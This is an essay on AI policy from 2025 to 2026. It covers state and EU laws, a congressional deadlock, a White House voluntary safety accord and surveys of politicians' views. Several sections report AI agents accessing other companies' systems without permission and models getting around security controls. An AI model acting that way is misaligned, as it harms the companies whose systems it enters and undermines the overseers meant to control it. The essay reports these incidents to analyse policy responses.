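New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, earlier in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with the wording of California's SB 53. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what legislators put back. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must also report incidents they reasonably believe have happened. New York also created an office to oversee AI.

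New York legislators wanted the law to ban the release of unsafe models and to cover companies based on how much they spend on computing. The final version drops the ban and bases coverage on revenue, which may exclude heavily funded start-ups and some Chinese firms. Within three months of its signing, California's SB 53 had become a ready-made proposal for another state. Hochul used it to weaken a stronger bill, while the bill's sponsors treated it as a minimum to build on. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the law's reported effective date.

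After the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws, opponents of those laws tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again. They then turned to the executive branch, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against them. The order directs federal agencies to challenge certain state laws, attach conditions to federal funding, and propose a preemption law to Congress. It does not overturn any state laws itself, as Taft's *Executive Order 14365* explains.

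Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later and wrote that the federal government did not care about protecting people from AI's harms. The order did not stop New York from legislating, though the threat of lawsuits may have discouraged other states. California and New York could depart from federal policy because their governors answered to different voters and did not need approval from Congress. The industry had weakened both states' laws but had not prevented them from passing.

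### How Europe delayed its rules

The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital rules. Parliament and the member states failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June, according to HaystackID (2026). The changes took effect just before the original deadline of 2 August.

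The amendments to the EU AI Act delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education. Stand-alone systems must comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and systems built into products from 2 August 2028. The new image of AI as an economic race probably contributed to the delay, since von der Leyen had promised to cut red tape the year before. But Pinsent Masons gives a more practical reason. Officials needed more time to prepare the standards and guidelines companies would use to comply. None of the four mechanisms covers a delay caused by a regulator's unfinished preparations. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the package also added regulation by banning more uses of AI and expanding the enforcement role of the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for the act.

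Measures that rested on executive action alone were the easiest to undo. Trump revoked Biden's order with one signature, while the EU took eight months to postpone part of a statute, and the statute survived. Opponents of state AI laws failed twice in Congress before turning to an executive order, which another president could revoke just as quickly. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the presidency changed parties while the governorships of California and New York did not. The renamed institutes are an exception. They survived, perhaps because the new governments found a use for them.

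### Mythos Preview and the stalemate in Congress

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a striking ability to find security flaws, gave governments a more concrete danger than they had faced in 2023. It did not break the deadlock in Congress. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026), a review of the unfinished technology bills published on 21 July, does not mention the model. Legislators were still divided over children's safety, copyright and state laws. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, had introduced a bill to require tests of frontier models before release and set up voluntary incident reporting, but Duball does not connect the bill with Mythos Preview. The executive branch can respond to a security problem without a new law, so the deadlock in Congress is weak evidence of how the executive branch responded.

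The House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left that year. Blackburn was promoting a package that combined children's safety and copyright rules with preemption of state AI laws. A year earlier she had helped defeat the moratorium, objecting that it would remove state protections for children. Her package was fairly consistent with that objection, since it would replace those protections with federal ones. She and Cruz met Trump on 20 July but did not get his final endorsement. House Republicans had passed a different children's safety package and were working with Democrats on a separate preemption bill.

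Anton Leicht had expected such a deadlock. Early in the year, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026), he argued that Democrats had little reason to compromise before the November elections. They could probably get the same laws on better terms from the next Congress, and meanwhile they could campaign against the technology industry. He predicted a brief policy window soon after the new Congress met in January 2027, when fewer members would be content to do nothing, and expected it to close once presidential candidates began campaigning on AI, probably late that year.

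## From the Hugging Face breach to the White House accord, July to December 2026

In July 2026, Congress was deadlocked over children's safety, copyright and state AI laws. That month OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had accessed the systems of Hugging Face without permission. Hugging Face is a company that hosts models and data shared by developers. Seven weeks later a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and within a week senators, company chiefs and President Trump were arguing about whether to slow AI down. By the end of September Trump and six companies had signed a voluntary agreement. Congress does not appear to have passed any law on frontier AI by early December.

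### July and August

A few members of Congress reacted quickly to the breach. On 23 July, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models. It was probably the bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, were promoting in September.

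Five days later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors.

The Trump administration preferred a voluntary arrangement. In August the White House gave a handful of companies the outline of a security framework for frontier models but did not publish the details, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked to see it, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for its release.

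The breach had a larger effect inside the industry. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) calls it a turning point that led OpenAI to slow the release of one of its models. OpenAI published an internal investigation in late August, with many details blacked out. A team from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, also investigated, but its work was limited in scope and incomplete.

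### The week of 8 September

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first and largest stage of training models. On 8 September he resigned in a post on X that drew more than 100 million views. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to build superintelligence.

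The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Also on 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules and emailed congressional offices. The rules would include independent assessment, incident reports, evaluations that a model must pass before release, and prompt written notice when a model got around security controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI could hardly have worked out such a detailed position overnight, so it had probably planned the request before Coxon resigned, though his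 post may have affected the timing.

Two senators wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman on 10 September. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into the breach and sent 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that week to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator set safety rules.

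News also broke that day that Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was privately negotiating an AI safety bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that they might introduce it as early as the following week.

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry must slow down. Altman agreed the same day and Elon Musk added his support, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

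The only binding AI safety measures of that week came from California. On the day Coxon resigned, Governor Newsom signed two bills that the legislature had already passed, so neither was a response to the resignation. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. The other sets up a registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from selling certain audits. The state has until 2028 and 2029 to carry them out. OpenAI had supported both as part of a strategy it called reverse federalism, in which states create a common standard that Congress can later adopt.

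### Republican leaders reject the alarm

Trump answered the company chiefs on 14 September, writing on his social network that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). He also argued that the government already had plenty of criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

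The House speaker, Mike Johnson, made a calmer version of the same argument. He said companies could police themselves and slow down if they wanted to, but a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Some Republican senators disagreed with Trump. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out rules before Congress wrote any into law. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on 15 September.

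Democrats wanted more action but did not agree on a plan. House Democrats met privately on 15 September to discuss AI, and Sanders held a briefing with researchers for senators the next day. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The article compares the debate with the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, when presidents and Congress acted quickly. In both crises, voters were already losing jobs, savings or relatives, whereas the breach had harmed a company that most of them had never heard of.

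### A Senate draft that never became a bill

Senate negotiators were considering fairly strong rules. Reuters, citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reported that companies might have to show they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a "duty of care" that the commerce secretary could enforce by demanding proof (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, reprinted in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

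Headlines about a "Senate AI bill" made the draft sound more advanced than it was. Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were still negotiating it and had not introduced it, so it had no formal sponsors or public text. It built on a bill by Thune and Klobuchar that a committee had approved in the previous Congress, but disputes remained over how strict the new rules should be and what would happen to state laws.

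Those disputes surfaced almost at once. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, raised concerns on 9 September, as Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). She opposed both a light-touch approach and preemption of state laws by a weak federal standard, while Cruz wanted any federal standard to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws. Everett and Gold reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that by 16 September the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut".

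On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that no committee would act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", Cruz said (Everett and Gold, 2026). He said that a committee could now take it up only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

Other members already had bills. The broadest was the Frontier Act by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Some safety advocates and Democrats disliked it because of its preemption clause. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had a narrower bill on testing and asked congressional leaders for a vote on it. They argued that recent incidents had removed any doubt about the damage AI agents could do online.

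| Sponsors | Main provision | Public text on 8 September? | What happened in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan (House) | Developers publish safety frameworks. Federal law overrides state laws on AI development for three years | Yes | Johnson planned no House action before the election |
| Hawley and Blumenthal (Senate) | The Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control | Yes | The sponsors asked for a vote but got no date |
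| Lieu and Moran (House) | Powerful models need a kill switch, and Homeland Security can order shutdowns | Yes, probably since July | Johnson planned no House action before the election |
| Warner (Senate) | Tests of frontier models before release, and voluntary incident reports | Yes, since July or earlier | Warner sought passage of a newer, stricter bill |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune (negotiators) | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models, preemption of state laws | No | Talks stalled without agreement |
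| Sanders and Casar | Ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | No, announced that week | Introduced, not passed |
| Kennedy (Senate) | Developers build in a shutdown mechanism | No, planned for 16 September | No date for a vote |
| Warner and Schatz (Senate) | A federal AI Safety Board with enforceable standards | No | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |

Congress was therefore better prepared than in 2023. Four safety bills had public texts when Coxon resigned, and three had sponsors from both parties. None had the support of the people who decide what reaches a vote. Thune and Cruz, who had that power in the Senate, were working on the unfinished draft.

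New bills also divided attention. Within three weeks, members of Congress announced or introduced at least three more, two of them with shutdown or testing provisions similar to those in existing bills. A Republican and a Democrat in the House founded a caucus for small AI businesses, partly to start work on a federal framework. A senator who wanted to appear concerned could support any of these efforts without helping any single bill win a majority.

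### Why the resignation drew more response than the breach

Some of September's activity was a delayed response to the breach. Hawley wrote that he was opening his inquiry because of what OpenAI's own investigation had found, and Van Hollen cited the breach in his request. But Hawley also mentioned that three Anthropic researchers had just put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The clearest evidence of Coxon's own influence is an account of the Senate talks that is hard to check. LaCasse relays a Semafor report in which anonymous people with knowledge of the talks said his resignation had largely motivated the bill.

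He may have been influential because colleagues confirmed what he said. A company can dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled, but Hubinger still held a senior job at Anthropic and had nothing obvious to gain by agreeing. In the smoke experiment that Yudkowsky cited, people ignored a danger when everyone around them looked calm. Hubinger's reply made it harder for Anthropic to appear unconcerned, and Hawley was using the researchers' estimates within two days.

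Insider warnings alone don't explain the difference. The heads of the leading companies had signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and more than 1,100 employees had signed the letter of July 2026. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, had resigned with a public complaint in May 2024, and some senators asked questions, but the reaction was nothing on this scale. The July letter's signatories asked for an international effort on technical tools, which is hard to turn into a headline, whereas Hubinger gave a number and admitted that his company had no plan.

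The summer recess may explain part of the delay. Congress usually leaves Washington in August and returns after Labor Day, which fell on 7 September, the day before Coxon resigned. OpenAI's investigation came out at the end of August, when few members were in Washington. But the recess did not cover the whole seven weeks. The House "kill switch" bill appeared in July, and a Senate committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act in August. Company chiefs have no recess, although they had reason to wait for legislators to return before making an appeal.

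The coming election gave candidates a reason to speak. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who was running for re-election, called for sweeping action, and Democrats could contrast their concern with Trump's dismissal. Because the election was already approaching in July, it explains the size of the response better than its timing. It also helps explain why so little followed. The House was about to leave for six weeks, and Democrats had a reason to wait, as Leicht had described.

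A fourth explanation is that incidents had accumulated. By the end of September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. Some of these reports came after Coxon resigned, so they may explain why concern lasted through the month more than why it rose so sharply on the 8th. The breach had also made warnings about losing control of AI easier to believe, because a company had already reported losing control of its agents. This fits Kingdon's view of focusing events.

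The subjects of the responses support this fourth explanation. Only the Sanders and Casar bill directly addressed Coxon's warning about a race to build self-improving superintelligence. Hawley investigated the breach, and OpenAI asked for rules on models that get around security controls. It seems likely that the resignation made politicians pay attention that week, while the breach gave them something specific to investigate and regulate.

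Confirmation by colleagues and accumulated incidents therefore explain the difference best, and the recess was a smaller cause. This is a judgement about one episode, and nobody can separate the effects precisely because Coxon's post, Hubinger's reply, OpenAI's request and the end of the recess all fell within about three days.

### Worried voters

Reuters/Ipsos polled the public from 17 to 20 September, soon after the resignation. About 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump therefore held the less popular view on the pace of development.

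Neither answer shows that AI would decide many votes. Someone can favour slower development and still choose a candidate because of prices, health care or immigration. To measure that, pollsters have to ask people to rank their concerns, and AI has usually ranked far below the economy. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said his voters consistently named AI as one of their top issues, if not the top one. But he was campaigning for a new House committee on AI, and people who raise a subject with their representative are not typical voters.

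Republican leaders acted as though delay would do them little political harm. Johnson did not promise a bill, even though most Americans favoured slowing down and his majority was at stake in an election seven weeks away. Data centres worried the party more. Communities across the country were objecting to their electricity use and local effects, and reporters asked Trump whether his support for building them would hurt Republicans in November. It is much harder for voters to hold a senator responsible for letting a frontier AI bill stall than to blame a particular official for a nearby data centre.

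### The accord of 29 September

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI 21 days after Coxon resigned and 15 days after the "hoax" post. Trump preferred "Super Intelligence" as the name for all AI, and that same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the companies committed in one page to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. They agreed to work with independent auditors who would check whether AI systems behaved as their designers intended. In direct response to the breach and similar incidents, they also said they would try to ensure that their tools did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

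Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it. The signatories left open the possibility that its steps could become laws or regulations "over time". Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

The agreement resembles the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to President Biden in July 2023, but it puts more emphasis on auditors and boards. Trump's agreement was much faster than Biden's, which came almost eight months after ChatGPT's release. It could be fast because it needed no vote and the White House asked companies for things that several of them already said they wanted.

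Signing the accord two weeks after the "hoax" post was also a smaller change of position than it seems. Johnson had announced on 15 September, the day after the post, that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. He was already arguing that companies could regulate themselves, and the accord put that argument in writing. Trump still opposed new restrictions, but he had accepted that he needed to be seen doing something about safety.

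Trump's ties to the companies may have made a voluntary deal more attractive. In 2025, Greg Brockman, who represented OpenAI at the meeting, and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not show what influenced the terms, and Trump had opposed regulating AI since his first week back in office.

On the day of the signing, Warner asked the Senate to pass a mandatory alternative by unanimous consent. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes his bill, which was too new to have a number. Under the bill, an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department would set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat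 to national security.

Cruz's objection was enough to block it. He said he shared the concerns about safety but thought the bill gave the board and the department too much power. He wanted a role for independent judges and rules on state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily. Warner did not offer preemption in reply. It was probably Cruz's most important condition, but offering it would have lost Warner support among Democrats. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching huge initial public offerings would put safety ahead of profit without a law.

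Hawley, a Republican, had called for mandatory testing in a newspaper article that morning. His party's leaders did not support him. Johnson left the White House meeting promising that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel", but he did not commit to a bill.

### The task force, the election and the December deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the administration's work on AI (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, headed it. It had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and was meant partly to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*,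 2026). As Downs observed, such a body may outlast the burst of concern that produced it, but a government can also point to it instead of passing a law.

Despite their welcome at the White House, AI company leaders were preparing for Democratic control of Congress, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026). Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. House Democrats had already discussed a select committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it, but members of the committees that already oversee AI had reason to resist losing some of their jurisdiction. Any such committee has to wait until the new Congress meets in January 2027.

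Cruz and Schatz had both named the lame-duck session as the next chance to act, but its first month does not seem to have produced a law. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress. Sanders was still calling for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December. The session had not ended, so a late agreement remained possible. Bills that do not pass expire with the old Congress, though their sponsors can reintroduce the same texts in the new one.

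In his 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei turned his September appeal into a legislative plan. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause, but proposed that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", an attempt by an established company to shape the rules for its own benefit.

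Amodei's outline came almost twelve weeks after Coxon resigned. If Congress had been ready to legislate in September, the outline would have come too late to influence the first draft. It may be better timed for January, when Leicht expected a short policy window, but someone still has to turn it into a bill.

On 3 December the heads of the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Standards for their internal controls and reviews by their boards are due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

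The deadlines let outsiders check whether each company has done what it agreed to do. The accord is still not binding, so a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no legal penalty. Much will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether they can publish their findings. If the task force takes its full 120 days, it will report around the beginning of February, a few weeks after the new Congress meets.

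## Whether attitudes changed or only attention

American politicians gave AI more attention in 2023, and again in the autumn of 2026. Their hearings, bills and posts don't show whether they also thought differently about it. To find out, researchers have to ask politicians the same questions before and after a shock, preferably in confidence. One group did this around the release of ChatGPT, though with local rather than national officials.

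### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships, one in the spring of 2022 and the other a year later. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls officials, drew random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents. It collected 524 complete responses in the first survey and 504 in the second. Both times, officials answered the same questions about AI's likely effects, whether the government should regulate it, and whether 15 particular policies would benefit the country.

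| Local officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| Expected AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Expected that effect to be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points in a year, a large change for such a general question. It rose most among Republicans, though the difference between the parties' shifts was not statistically significant. The second sample contained slightly more Republicans than the first, so a change in party mix can't explain the rise.

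Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in officials' support for any of the 15 policies, or in the effects they expected AI to have on specific things such as jobs, surveillance and mental health. This is odd, since the officials surveyed in 2023 were much gloomier about AI overall than those surveyed in 2022.

Part of the explanation may be statistical. Each official saw only five of the 15 policies, so roughly 170 officials judged each policy in each wave. In one version of the analysis, the plausible change in support for rules on safe and fair AI systems ranged from a small fall to a rise as large as the one in general support for regulation. When the researchers treated "don't know" answers as missing instead of neutral, a combined measure of AI's expected benefits did fall significantly.

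Many officials may also have already favoured particular rules without thinking of them as AI regulation. Over both waves, 80% supported stricter data privacy rules and 72% supported rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, but only 64% agreed that the government should regulate AI. ChatGPT may have changed what officials understood by "regulating AI" more than it changed which rules they wanted.

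The survey has other weaknesses. Each wave sampled different people, so it cannot show that any individual's views changed, and officials who answer such surveys may be more interested in AI than most. The typical municipality in the sample had about 5,000 residents, and most respondents did not expect to make decisions about AI soon. They could therefore support regulation without having to write or defend any. Hatz and colleagues think further jumps in support are likely as AI advances, but a single rise is weak evidence for that prediction.

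### National legislators, officials and their staff

Some specialists wanted new rules well before ChatGPT. Clifford Chance's *New data finds tech policy experts are optimistic* (2021) describes a survey of 1,000 technology policymakers and professionals, who largely agreed that the era of self-regulation was over. The full report, Clifford Chance (2021), found no consensus on what should replace it. Clifford Chance is a law firm with a commercial interest in the subject, but the finding is still a reason not to date all support for regulation to 2023.

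The consultancy Penta Group has asked federal policymakers which areas most need additional regulation, and AI ranked first each time. *Ethics, sustainability or education?* reports that 43% of more than 1,000 senior policymakers in Washington put AI in their top three, in a Penta survey apparently from spring 2024. The figure for senior EU policymakers was similar, at 46%. Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports that the American figure was 51% by early 2026, in a survey of 2,060 policymakers and senior staff.

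The American increase is hard to interpret because Penta changed the list of options between the surveys, adding firearms and vaccines among others. A subject can also rise in a ranking because respondents have become less worried about something else. Still, the figures don't suggest that policymakers lost interest in AI regulation when the White House turned against it in 2025.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2024) polled 118 senior congressional staff in February 2024, and 14% expected AI regulation to pass that year. In another edition of the survey from about the same time, 63% said the member they worked for thought it important to prioritise legislation on AI's risks. The share was 71% among staff for Democrats and 55% among staff for Republicans. With about a hundred respondents, chance alone could move the overall figure by nine or ten points, and staff may misjudge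 what their employers think.

By April 2026, only 11% of congressional staff expected a federal AI framework to pass before the end of that Congress, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). These forecasts are weak evidence of what anyone wanted, but they show that most staff did not take lawmakers' interest in AI as a sign that a law was coming.

There is less evidence from Britain. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), for which YouGov surveyed 108 MPs in May 2023, found that 44% were optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood its implications for society. UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) reported that only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI.

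Since then the campaign group ControlAI has asked British politicians to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatures, 93 from the two houses at Westminster and the rest from the devolved legislatures. lgonza and a co-author report in an assessment of the campaign that 48.5% of politicians who did not support the statement before meeting ControlAI went on to sign it. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they disclose.

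A success rate near one half suggests that many politicians were not firmly opposed, but it doesn't show whether the meetings changed their minds. The briefing may have persuaded some, while others may have already agreed but never been asked. Politicians who accepted a meeting were probably more sympathetic than those who refused. ControlAI could test the effect of its briefings by giving them to a randomly chosen half of willing politicians first, and asking both halves for their views before and after those briefings.

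### Counting what members of Congress say

Public statements cover more politicians than surveys do, but they are a worse guide to belief. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an analysis from January 2026, used one language model to search for statements on AI by every member of Congress and another to score them. Roughly 20 members, about 4% of Congress, seemed to take AGI seriously. The scores are noisy, as the analysis acknowledges. The search also found no substantial quotes from 151 members, who may still have opinions.

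Members who take AGI seriously don't necessarily want to restrict it. The list contains about as many Republicans as Democrats, but the writer judged that seven of those listed, six of them Republicans, worried mainly or only about losing a race with China. Democrats were more likely to worry about a danger to all of humanity.

NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, a mid-2026 count, found a much sharper party divide. Its reporter sorted 256 members by their statements and bills. Nearly 70% of Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical. The reporter usually counted members who sponsored new safeguards as critical, so the count partly measures support for regulation. That would explain why the two analyses differ, and it fits the local survey, in which the parties expected similar effects from AI but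 disagreed over policy.

Congressional aides may be less divided than their employers appear. In a survey covered by HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* and the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (February 2026), 57% favoured a mix of federal and state AI rules, with almost identical support in both parties. Only 37% wanted federal rules alone, which was President Trump's position. Aides are younger than members and don't face voters, so their agreement is only a hint that members' private views are closer than their public ones.

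### Four ways a position can move

A senator who was silent about AI in 2022 and demands regulation in 2026 may have changed her mind. She may have believed in regulation all along and only now feel free to say so. Or her underlying concerns may be the same, but she is now thinking about a different side of AI. The change could also come from a new senator in the same seat. All four look alike in a count of speeches, but they would produce different results in a confidential survey that followed individuals over time.

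| Process | Her confidential answers | Her public statements |
|---|---|---|
| She changes her mind | Change, including on specific questions | Change, perhaps later |
| She reveals an old view | Stay the same | Change |
| A successor takes her seat | Stay the same | Stay the same, but the legislature's average changes |
| She attends to a different side | Stay the same on specifics, while her overall judgement changes | Change with the subject of debate |

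Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s, describes a gradual change of mind. He said he had become much more worried over five years because evolution has often favoured deception in living things and he saw an analogy with AI. Experience with AI could also change other people's minds. In Penta's 2026 survey, 27% of respondents said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026).

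The replacement of officeholders explains some of the largest policy changes, such as the end of Biden's executive order. It also complicates comparisons over time. More than half of the MPs elected to the House of Commons in July 2024 were new, so the MPs whom YouGov surveyed in 2023 and those who signed ControlAI's statement are largely different people.

To estimate how new members might affect AI policy, Penta scored 161 candidates in the six states that held primaries on 2 June 2026. The scale ran from −100 (shut AI down) to +100 (set it free). Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34. If 30 of the 435 House seats went from an average Republican to an average Democrat, the average score of the House would fall by only about 4.5 points. But those 30 seats could change which party holds the majority and chairs every committee.

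The local survey fits the fourth process best, because overall judgements moved and specific ones mostly did not. National politicians can also move quickly between aspects of the subject. At the June 2025 House hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* of people fighting machines that had escaped human control. He then warned that China was trying to dominate AGI and would use it to "surveil and suppress us" (U.S. Congress, 2025). A listener could take the clip and the warning together as an argument for slowing down or for speeding up.

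### Hidden opinions and thresholds

People sometimes publicly express a preference they don't hold because they fear how others will react to their real one. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he argues that each person weighs the discomfort of pretending against the risk of speaking out, which falls as more people do so. Since people see only what others say in public, an opinion that most of them hold can seem rare. Kuran had earlier used this idea to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

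The sociologist Mark Granovetter had shown in 1978 how sensitive such situations can be. In his model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she joins them. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts a riot alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which is enough to bring in the person with threshold 2, and each newcomer brings in the next until all 100 have joined.

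If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the person with a threshold of 0 still riots, but nobody else is willing to join just one other, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference too small for an opinion poll to detect.

The example is artificially neat, but smoother distributions can behave the same way. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About four people in a hundred end up joining if the standard deviation is 12, but practically everyone does if it is 13. The slightly wider curve has a few more people with very low thresholds, and they are enough to bring in the rest.

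In a legislature, "joining" might mean saying publicly that AI could escape human control. The model implies that a small event can set off a large shift, so the size of a shift is a poor guide to the size of its cause. Hubinger's endorsement of Coxon may have been such an event. The model also implies that almost nobody could predict the date of a shift, because a forecaster would need to know the thresholds of the few people most willing to speak, and whose example each of them follows. Most surveys measure average opinion, which would not be enough. Long silence is also poor evidence of contentment, and a failed attempt to start a movement does not show that the next will fail.

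Some evidence suggests that members of Congress have concerns about AI that they don't voice publicly. Rep. Min's office posted an account of a quiet roundtable in April 2026 where members of both parties aired fears about AI. One Republican, John McGuire of Virginia, worried that an AI system might refuse to let American forces take lethal action. NOTUS also found that some Democrats disliked being labelled critics of AI. After it asked members to check their labels, anxious staff called and wrote to say their employers had more nuanced views, and about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed".

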